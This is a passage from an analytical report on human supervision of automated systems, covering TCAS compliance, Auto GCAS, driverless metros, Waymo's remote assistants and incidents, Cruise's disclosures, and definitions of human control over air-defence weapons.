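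Michalski and Drozdowski write that their study is "not well placed" to determine whether poor compliance makes flying less safe, but they did compare how far apart aircraft passed in the closest encounters. By Method B, seven crews that followed a climb or descend instruction passed an average of about 460 feet above or below the other aircraft. For 26 crews that did not respond, the average was about 280 feet, and the smallest distance was 24 feet.

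This pattern would be expected if compliance helps, but seven cases are too few to measure the effect. Measuring it would also require knowing how far apart the aircraft would have passed without TCAS. The pattern partly reverses for instructions to level off. Among aircraft that had been climbing, those whose pilots responded weakly passed at a greater average distance than those whose pilots complied. The aircraft can be closest long after such an instruction, so the distance may have little to do with the pilot's response.

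Most failures to comply therefore do no harm, because the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. But when EUROCONTROL analysed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close en route, it found that crews had failed to follow an advisory in two of the seven most severe, and that only luck had prevented a collision both times. Blajev and Drozdowski report an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about a fifth, and note that better compliance would cut it further.

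Engineers have changed TCAS to cope with crews that do not comply. Version 7.1, which is now compulsory in Europe, can detect that one aircraft is not responding correctly and reverse the instruction to the other, even in a case like Überlingen. It does so only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four seconds remain, because pilots need time to respond to each instruction.

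Some crews fly without TCAS resolution advisories. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was not operating on 1.4%. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that gives traffic warnings but no resolution advisories. They believe crews had usually selected this mode by mistake. The error is easy to miss because other aircraft still appear on the display.

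More recent public figures are scarce. IATA recommends Method B and planned to add it in 2025 to a data dashboard for participating airlines. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, notes that crews have reported more advisories since 2022 than before, but this increase does not show how well crews followed them. Airlines can measure compliance more accurately with their own flight recorders than a radar study can, but they typically keep the results private.

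### When the autopilot flies the advisory

HindSight (2008), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, attributed late, excessive and opposite responses to surprise and stress. Airbus's solution was to let the autopilot carry out the advisory. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes the sequence:

1. When TCAS gives a traffic advisory, the autopilot prepares the new mode.
2. When a resolution advisory follows, the autopilot starts the manoeuvre. It aims for a vertical speed slightly beyond the minimum that TCAS requires.
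3. Once the conflict is over, it returns towards the altitude selected before the advisory.

The manoeuvre begins within three to five seconds, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. The pilots monitor the autopilot instead of carrying out the instruction themselves, and can take over at any time. They can also fly the manoeuvre by hand, using guidance on the display. They tell the controller what is happening, and afterwards choose how to return to the controller's instructions. The autopilot does not assess whether the advisory makes sense, so the crew have to decide this within a few seconds.

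All A350s and A380s have this function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. In September 2021, it was active on 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft. Many of the others already had the necessary equipment, and their owners only had to activate the function.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This is similar to the 83% of simulator runs in which Pritchett's pilots allowed automatic execution. Airbus does not say how many advisories there were. One short-haul airline had an advisory about every 3,300 flights, and at that rate the Airbus flights would have had only about 40. Long-haul flights last longer, so the real number could be higher.

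The 91% shows that pilots accept the function, but not that it prevents collisions or even improves compliance. The radar study cannot show either effect, because it did not separate aircraft with the function from those without it. A useful test would compare the two groups within the same airline, with similar routes and training.

Airbus has also tried to reduce unnecessary advisories. If TCAS gives a traffic advisory when an aircraft is close to its assigned level, a second function makes the autopilot slow the climb or descent, so that an instruction to level off is no longer needed. Pilots would get fewer advisories in situations that the controller has already made safe, which might make them take the remaining ones more seriously. But they would also encounter advisories even more rarely and depend more on training to recognise them.

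### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force automated a similar decision for pilots who may be unable to respond. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in 2014 and later on the F-35. A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness as blood drains from the brain, which makes a warning useless. A pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching, and a warning may come too late.

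The aircraft's computer holds a digital map of the terrain and continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. The computer carries out this manoeuvre only when that path is about to come within a set margin of the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

The computer can wait longer than a pilot before pulling out of a dive, because it starts the manoeuvre without delay and a pilot first has to notice the danger. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres of height while pulling out at that force, and another 177 metres for every second of delay.

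The engineers made the system wait because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In practice, it acts when a competent pilot who was aware of the danger would already have pulled up. The engineers gave preventing a collision lower priority than making sure the system did no harm itself and stayed out of the pilot's way. The pilot can override the manoeuvre with a switch on the control stick or turn the system off.

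In 2016, a student pilot on a training flight with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a steep dive at supersonic speed. The instructor saw this from another aircraft and called on the student to recover, but could not take control of the jet. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive.

By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving about a dozen F-16s and their pilots. This is stronger evidence than the Airbus figure because it counts apparent rescues instead of acceptance. It is still an estimate, since a few pilots might have recovered by themselves. A full assessment would also need to count the crashes the system failed to prevent and the unnecessary manoeuvres it made.

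Auto GCAS solves an easier problem than TCAS because the ground does not move, and avoiding it requires no cooperation from another crew. Even when an Airbus autopilot follows a TCAS advisory perfectly, avoiding a collision can still depend on what the other aircraft does, and its crew might ignore their instruction.

### Trains without drivers

Metro engineers use a standard scale with four main grades of automation:

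| Grade | What the train does | What staff on board do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment enforces signals or speed limits | Drive the train and operate the doors | Many older lines |
| 2 | Drives between stations | Close the doors, start the train and watch the line | Victoria line, London |
| 3 | Drives without anyone in the cab | Operate the doors and deal with emergencies | Docklands Light Railway, London |
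| 4 | Runs unattended, including the doors | Nothing; no staff are needed on board | Copenhagen Metro |

UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted 64 lines at the highest grade of automation in 2018, covering 1,026 kilometres in 42 cities. The total has grown considerably since then. Riyadh alone has added six driverless lines, totalling about 176 kilometres, which opened in stages from December 2024.

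Control room staff on an unattended line can watch, hold and reroute trains and talk to passengers. If a train stops between stations, they can try to restart it remotely or send a colleague to drive it by hand. They usually have minutes to decide, because a stationary train in a tunnel is uncomfortable for passengers but seldom dangerous. The exceptions are fire, smoke, and passengers who force the doors and walk along the track.

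A widespread fault can still overload the control room, as the theory of supervision predicts. If a power failure stops 20 trains, a few people have to reassure passengers, establish what happened and arrange 20 recoveries. But each train can stay where it is until staff reach it, so the shortage mainly causes delay.

Much of the safety of driverless metros comes from how the track is built and equipped. The trains usually run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, with no road crossings, and many lines have platform doors that open only when a train is in position. Lines in Vancouver and Nuremberg use sensors that detect someone on the track at a station and stop approaching trains. The trains therefore do not need to recognise pedestrians or predict what they will do.

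Barriers can also protect people better than a driver can. A train that enters a station at 60 kilometres per hour and brakes at 1.3 metres per second squared needs about 107 metres to stop, plus 17 metres for each second the driver takes to react. If someone falls onto the track 50 metres ahead, even an alert driver cannot stop in time. A platform door prevents the fall whether or not the train has a driver.

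Serious accidents on unattended lines have been rare, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to automation. These lines are newer on average than lines with drivers, and more of them have platform doors and modern signalling. A fair comparison would be between similar lines, or between the same line before and after conversion, but even those results could mislead. For example, Paris installed platform doors on Line 1 when it removed the drivers, so a fall in accidents there would not show which change was responsible.

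Driverless trains have also had accidents. In 1993, an unattended train in Osaka did not stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people. In 2019, a train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, while the rest of the control system operated as if they had received it. A driver would probably have noticed immediately, but there was no driver on board. At Kelana Jaya, by contrast, a person driving manually took a train the wrong way.

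Removing drivers therefore prevents errors caused by tiredness or misread signals but introduces others, because designers must anticipate faults that a driver would have caught by common sense. In Yokohama, for example, the system needed a check that the motors had changed direction before it let the train move.

### When a person can be left out of the fast decision

Auto GCAS and unattended trains work under favourable conditions. Their tasks are narrow, because Auto GCAS only has to decide when to pull up, and an unattended train has to control its speed, stops and doors. Engineers can describe the surroundings in advance with a terrain map or a closed track. When something is wrong, it is also usually safe for the aircraft to climb or the train to stop. An unnecessary climb takes up a few seconds of a pilot's time, and an unnecessary stop delays passengers by a few minutes.

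In 2003, Patriot's automatic mode met only the first of these conditions. Its task of intercepting ballistic missiles was narrow, but friendly aircraft used the same sky, and neither firing nor holding fire was a safe default. Automatic action can be unsafe even when there is too little time for a human to approve it.

TCAS lies somewhere in between. Its task is narrow, and the motion of two aircraft is easy to predict for half a minute unless one of the crews does something unexpected. This is a good reason to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, since compliance on both aircraft would remove most of the uncertainty. If only one aircraft has the function, its crew still depends on the other aircraft's pilot, who may respond late, weakly or not at all.

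These successes may not be typical of automation in general, because engineers chose tasks that suited machines and, for metros, rebuilt the surroundings to make the task easier. People still did the slower work of maintaining tracks, updating maps and deciding when to take a system out of service. The overrun at Yokohama and the undetected train at Fort Totten both began with equipment faults that inspection or better design would have had to catch before the trains moved.

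## Driverless car fleets and their remote assistants

A metro control room can usually leave a stopped train where it is, but a robotaxi that stops in traffic may block an ambulance. Robotaxi companies therefore employ remote assistants, who help when a car's software can't reliably determine what to do. In the year to November 2026, Waymo's assistants fell far behind during a power cut, and one of them gave a car wrong information about a school bus. They apparently played no part when several cars drove into a closed stretch of freeway. Over the same period, Waymo continued to report far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have.

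### What a remote assistant does

In February and March 2026, seven American companies described their remote staff in letters to Senator Edward Markey, among them *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a company that runs driverless trucks. A request in Waymo's fleet goes roughly like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an object blocking its lane. It may send a request even if it could proceed confidently.
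2. Waymo's software assigns the request to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The assistant looks at the scene through the car's cameras, then answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks a suggested path against what its sensors detect, and can reject it.
5. The assistant returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from another car.

Companies differ in what their remote assistants can see and do. Zoox's can also see the car's planned actions, and Motional's can see outside the car but not into the cabin. Most companies do not let their assistants steer. Tesla's may take over as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles per hour and never exceeding 10. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had used it only in training.

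A Waymo car remains responsible for its own driving while it waits for a remote assistant to answer, and it usually resolves the question before anyone does. Motional's cars typically stop first. If nobody responds to an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars between requests. This spares them long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly, but a car must detect its own uncertainty before a person can help. Assistants also do not prevent collisions. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself. An assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

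### Staffing and delays

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) put the number of assistants on duty worldwide at about 70 in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although some of the cars are always parked or charging. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, but Waymo has published no staff figure for that month. The other six companies gave no numbers from which to calculate a ratio.

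Waymo also refused to say how often its cars request help, but its other figures set a rough upper limit. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour that an assistant was on duty. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds and assistants are busy 70% of the time, the level at which performance fell in the drone experiments. Each assistant could then answer 84 requests an hour, or one for every four miles driven. Assistants may actually answer far fewer, and the estimate excludes requests that the cars resolved themselves.

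The letters and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office, give these locations and transmission delays:

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
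| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from US sites, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and Markey's office objects to the longer delay and to their lack of American driving licences. The delay would matter a good deal if they were steering, since research cited in the report suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It matters much less for advice, because a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers only 1.3 metres in the additional tenth of a second, and a stopped car doesn't move. A request can wait far longer than that for a free assistant. Waymo gives its average response time only as "a matter of seconds" and does not disclose the worst case.

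Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's take ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work. The vigilance experiments support a schedule closer to May Mobility's.

### How far the cars cooperate

Robotaxis in one fleet use the same maps and software, and a central system sends the cars to passengers. None of the seven letters describes cars that negotiate manoeuvres with each other, for example to decide which should reverse out of a narrow street.

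Even this limited cooperation can make the cars fail at the same time, because they tend to hesitate for the same reason and send their requests for help to the same few dozen people.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and was still adapting them to a much larger fleet.

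The cars coped at first, but a Waymo manager told city supervisors that the trouble grew as the power cut continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The cars met more and more dark signals, and their requests began to overload the assistants. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at junctions and in traffic lanes.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Other accounts give a figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the same car could have stopped several times. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, over four for each long stoppage. The cars could therefore handle most of the junctions, but the others still produced more requests for help than the remote staff could answer.

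The city's transport planning agency, SFCTA, reports that staff had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Calling Waymo did not help much, because people who could see the problem in the street could not reach the staff who might have moved the cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

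The assistants were overloaded, as in the earlier example of 200 vehicles needing help at once. The overload began with a design decision to make the cars ask for confirmation at dark signals, which they could treat as four-way stops without help. This rule was harmless only while few cars asked at the same time. Waymo has since given the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively. It also told the supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, which suggests that its earlier way of sorting requests was inadequate.

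Waymo did have one effective control over the whole fleet. During the power cut, it suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. Waymo could do this without answering each car separately, and doing it earlier would probably have prevented many of the stoppages. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company did not give California's utilities commission a timeline in January, so it is hard to judge how much earlier it could have acted.

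The stoppages also raise doubts about how to classify these cars. Engineers call a car "Level 4" if it can reach a safe state without human help, and "Level 3" if a person must be ready to take over. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not. On that view, remote assistants help make the car safe, and a company needs enough of them to meet peak demand.

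### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop when a school bus displays flashing red lights and extends its stop arms, because children may be crossing the road. During the 2025 school year, the Austin school district recorded 19 incidents in which Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus.

Most of these cases seem to have begun with the software. In December 2025, Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo had already updated the software of all 3,067 affected cars.

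On the morning of 12 January 2026, a person made the mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. An empty Waymo car approached a bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
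4. Another car passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

Nobody was hurt. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered wrongly. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence was to blame. Neither seems likely, because the assistant was working in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus had its lights on and its arms out the whole time. The assistant may have misread a poor image, and may also have thought there was no need to stop because other drivers were passing the bus.

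All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. This safeguard works when an assistant suggests a path and the car can detect a cyclist in it. It is much weaker when the car asks about a fact, because the car asks when it cannot determine the answer itself. In this case, the assistant's "No" allowed the car to stop taking precautions.

Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or have the car wait until the bus leaves. Either would usually cause little delay, since waiting for a bus takes a minute or so. The same caution would cause much more delay at 7,000 dark traffic signals.

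The problem continued after the software update. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the NTSB had begun looking into another Austin case, from 25 March.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the update had worked. The inquiry is still running. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Apart from the January case, the public record rarely shows whether an assistant was involved.

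### The freeway closure

In early November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, another Waymo reached a line of police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap.

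California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV told KQED that repeated incursions into construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country.

Waymo's safety committee had begun reviewing similar events in April, and in June the company recalled 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might drive through a construction zone at speed because it failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars after the November incidents. One recall concerned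 closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals.

The DMV's explanation does not mention remote assistants, and they were probably not involved. A car that does not recognise a closure has nothing to trigger a request for help. Even if it requested help, it would travel about 145 metres at 65 miles per hour while waiting five seconds for an answer. Police officers intervened on the road, and Waymo's engineers and the regulators did so over days or months.

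### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, according to a Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. In its letter to Markey, Waymo gave an earlier figure of 90% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 127 million miles. The two percentages cover different kinds of crash, so they do not show that the cars became less safe.

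Such comparisons set Waymo's crashes per mile against an estimate for people driving in the same areas. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles. Over 270 million miles, they would have about 1,080 and Waymo's cars would have about 194. Chance could not plausibly explain a difference that large.

Waymo carried out the analysis itself, and the estimate for human drivers is less certain than the one for robotaxis. Analysts have to correct for minor crashes that people do not report to the police. They also have to match the roads and times of day, because a mile on a freeway is less risky than a mile in a city centre. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, which is reasonable when asking whether robotaxis make the roads safer, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat.

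Deaths are too rare to compare in this way. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, in a little over 3 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, only three or four deaths would be expected in 270 million miles.

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people, but it is of little use for judging human supervision. It measures cars and assistants together, so it cannot show how many crashes the assistants prevented or caused. It also misses the three events described above. A car that blocks an ambulance or passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count, even if a patient suffers from the delay.

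### What Cruise showed its staff and regulators

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had problems with both the information its remote staff needed from its cars and the information regulators needed from the company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Because its software had misjudged the collision, it then tried to pull over to reach a safe state, dragging her about six metres and making her injuries worse.

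Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that an early video sent to the remote assistance centre showed the collision but not the dragging. The day after the collision, Cruise employees tried to play a longer video to regulators over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging aloud. The California DMV said it had seen only the video up to the car's first stop. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 (Hawkins, 2023, *California DMV suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit ‘effective immediately’*).

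San Francisco officials had already complained in August 2023 that Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). The city's own records showed stops lasting from minutes to hours.

### Rules for remote staff

California now regulates remote staff more closely than it did during the power cut. The DMV's 2026 rules include new standards for remote operations personnel, according to Automotive Fleet. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that emergency officials can also order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. People at the scene can therefore direct many cars at once, without persuading an assistant to move each one.

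Since 1 July 2026, a separate state law has required companies to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is much shorter than 53 minutes, but the operator who answers may still be unable to move the car. A San Francisco fire chief told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes could not.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistants, according to Markey's office. NHTSA collects crash reports and can seek recalls. It also attached training and reporting conditions to an exemption that lets Zoox use remote guidance. Markey has called for wider federal oversight.

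Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously, so the arrangement relies on the car to detect when it needs help, but the law makes the supervisor responsible for responding.

### What the companies leave out

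None of the seven companies told Markey how often its cars need help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not very informative, because the cars resolve most of them before an assistant answers. That objection is fair, but Waymo also withheld the share of requests in which an assistant's answer changed what the car did. It said that competitors could learn from such figures.

The figures companies do publish can be hard to interpret. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% more recently. This decline in share does not show that the total number of interactions fell, though Motional's cars may have become better at driving around obstacles. Motional also says remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss, while Waymo declined to list such events.

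In an independent audit in 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's training and daily operations followed the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. However, good training and procedures did not prevent a long queue of requests for remote assistance in San Francisco that December.

Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, so it could calculate how often assistants give wrong answers and how long cars wait during the busiest hour. At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster.

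## Surveys of weapons, definitions of control and state policy

Outsiders who study weapons rarely have operating records, so they work mostly from what manufacturers and defence ministries publish. Bode and Watts did this for air defence systems and concluded that decades of use have lowered the standard of human control without anyone openly deciding to lower it. Diplomats in Geneva argued about that standard until 21 November 2026. They agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons but did not agree on whether the rules would be binding.

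### A catalogue of 28 air defence systems

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had already listed 56 air defence systems in a dataset of 381 weapons, and the researcher Heather Roff had scored 284 weapons on 18 capabilities, such as homing and identifying targets. Bode and Watts chose to study fewer systems in more detail, and described each one in words instead of scoring it. At least 60 states have operated these systems.

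| Type | Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in weapons | Last defence of a ship or base, out to about 15 km | 11 | Phalanx, Goalkeeper, Pantsir-S1 |
| Area defence | Protecting a region, a military formation or a group of ships | 11 | Patriot, Iron Dome, S-400, Buk-M2 |
| Ballistic missile defence | Intercepting ballistic missiles at long range | 6 | Aegis, Arrow, THAAD |

The selection covers all three types, the main producing countries and the period since the 1970s. Twelve of the systems are American or Russian. Bode and Watts deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners had considered acceptable. They also chose three systems that had shot down airliners: Aegis in 1988, a Buk over Ukraine in 2014 and a Tor-M1 over Tehran in 2020.

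Each entry covers a system's history, users, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Two figures serve as rough measures of human control: the time between detecting and engaging a target in automatic mode, and the number of targets the system can handle at once. Bode and Watts chose them partly because manufacturers publish them. Both figures describe the limits of a system's performance. A crew whose weapon can respond in six seconds may have been watching the target for several minutes, and a system that can track 100 targets may face only one.

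Published figures can also mislead. Justin Bronk, an air power analyst, told Bode and Watts that advertised ranges apply to large aircraft that turn slowly, such as tankers. The range is probably much shorter against a low-flying, agile target. The word "autonomous" is also ambiguous, because some manufacturers use it for a battery that can work without the rest of its network.

The sources also rarely record how long crews leave a weapon in automatic mode. This duration could matter more than the weapon's response time, because over several hours friendly aircraft may enter the area and the weapon may fire more than once before anyone reconsiders the setting.

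### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts use the catalogue to support an argument about norms, meaning shared ideas of what is appropriate, which people may follow without ever writing them down. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Missiles became faster and harder to stop. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with anti-ship missiles in 1967, navies wanted defences that reacted more quickly.
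2. Engineers automated detection, tracking and the choice of target, and left operators to supervise.
3. These weapons spread. By 2017, more than 20 states had bought Phalanx guns, and 89 states operated air defences of some kind.
4. Armed forces came to regard the operator's small role as normal, although nobody had debated it in public.
5. Diplomats then discussed future weapons and largely ignored existing ones, so this small role could become the accepted standard for new weapons too.

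Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to software that helps commanders choose targets and to loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target. Many governments have signed declarations in favour of human control. In Bode's view, how their forces use weapons determines what those declarations mean.

The first three steps are well documented. The fourth is about what officers and officials consider acceptable. A list of features cannot show that, or how crews use the features. For example, when the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away in January 2024, the gun may or may not have been in automatic mode.

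A list of a weapon's features can also draw attention to the wrong cause. According to Iranian investigators, the Tor-M1 crew who shot down the Ukrainian airliner over Tehran had moved their launcher without realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to be coming from another direction. The operator then fired without permission. Both were human mistakes that no one would have predicted from the weapon's automatic functions. The case does support another part of Bode and Watts's argument, since the operator neither understood the situation nor checked what the screen showed.

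Official statements are better evidence for the fourth step. In 2014, a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that a person assesses every target in British operations, with a few exceptions, including the Phalanx gun, in which the machine finds the target. Even then, he said, "a human is required to authorise weapons release". But British doctrine describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx destroys incoming rockets by itself. The two statements are compatible only if switching on the automatic mode counts as authorising whatever the gun then fires at. If he meant that, he was treating a very small human role as sufficient, as Bode and Watts would expect.

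The history of Patriot fits the argument less well, because the US Army added the Weapon Safe setting after the losses of 2003. Bode and Watts regard such changes as tactical, because the changes did not lead armed forces to reconsider automation as a whole. Still, the Patriot case shows that a military can take back some of the authority it has given to a machine.

The fourth step also has a simpler explanation. Officials may accept automatic fire against missiles because missiles are fast and have nobody on board, without accepting it for anything else. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could look for cases in which officials cite air defence to justify automation against people, or in situations where a crew has plenty of time to decide. Until they find such cases, the order of events is consistent with Bode and Watts's argument but does not prove that practice changed anyone's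 standard.

### One gun and six definitions

On 25 February 1991, Iraqi forces fired two anti-ship missiles at the American battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. One fell into the sea, and a British destroyer shot down the other. The Missouri had released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. Two or three miles away, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode. The gun targeted the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri, causing little damage.

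The Jarrett's weapon fired at the chaff without anyone on board choosing to fire, in a mode that someone had selected. Definitions of human control differ on how much selecting the mode counts.

Article 36 wants a person to start each attack, and Bode and Watts want the operator to be able to question the choice of target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two tests, neither of which requires anyone to approve a shot: whether the weapon responded to people's reasons (which they call "tracking"), and whether responsibility traces to someone who understood what the weapon could do.

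The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the Pentagon does not take the phrase to require manual control. Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts supervised weapons from this review if they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks and shoot at objects rather than people, a description that Phalanx fits almost exactly.

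A fifth group defines control through limits that people set beforehand. In 2015, Dutch government advisers described a "wider loop" that includes planning the attack and choosing the weapon and the target. Others, including French officials, speak of human command, meaning that a commander must understand the weapon well enough to decide on its use, set its task and answer for the result.

| Definition | An ordinary missile interception | The burst that hit the Missouri |
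|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No control | No control |
| Bode and Watts | Doubtful in a few seconds | No control |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control, if someone understood the gun's weaknesses | No control, because the gun did not track anyone's reasons |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgment | Probably the same, but with a safety failure |
| Limits set beforehand | Control, if the limits suit the situation | Little control, because the limits allowed fire towards a friendly ship |
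| Human command | Control | Control, if the captain knew the risk |

The verdicts on the ordinary interception differ mainly because of timing. Article 36 considers the moment of firing, while under the last three definitions a decision made minutes or hours earlier is enough. Article 36 could reach a milder verdict if it counted the defence against several missiles as a single attack, which the crew began by switching on the gun.

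The judgment on the Missouri also depends on whether a bad result counts against control. Under the directive, the crew could have exercised appropriate judgment while the gun malfunctioned. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the crew had lost control, because everyone involved wanted to protect the Missouri and the gun endangered it. Their account is useful for linked or neighbouring machines, since each ship's defences worked more or less as designed and caused harm only in combination. But the verdict on the ordinary interception depends on what the Jarrett's captain knew about chaff, which is not in the public account.

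The looser definitions of control are easier to satisfy. A captain who checks which ships and aircraft are nearby before ordering automatic mode has exercised some judgement, but a captain who leaves it on all week has exercised very little and could still claim to be in command.

### Is a person in the loop an illusion?

Critics argue that the operator often makes no real difference. Bode points to idle periods followed by sudden overload, a system too complex to follow, and very little time, problems much like those Bainbridge found in process plants. An operator who nearly always approves then adds a step to the process without acting as a check on it.

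A nominal supervisor can also do harm. A real missile comes closer while the person assesses it. The person may also act on a false belief despite correct data, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Designers and commanders may test the system less carefully because they expect the operator to catch errors. An operator who misses an error may take the blame for faults that others built into the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

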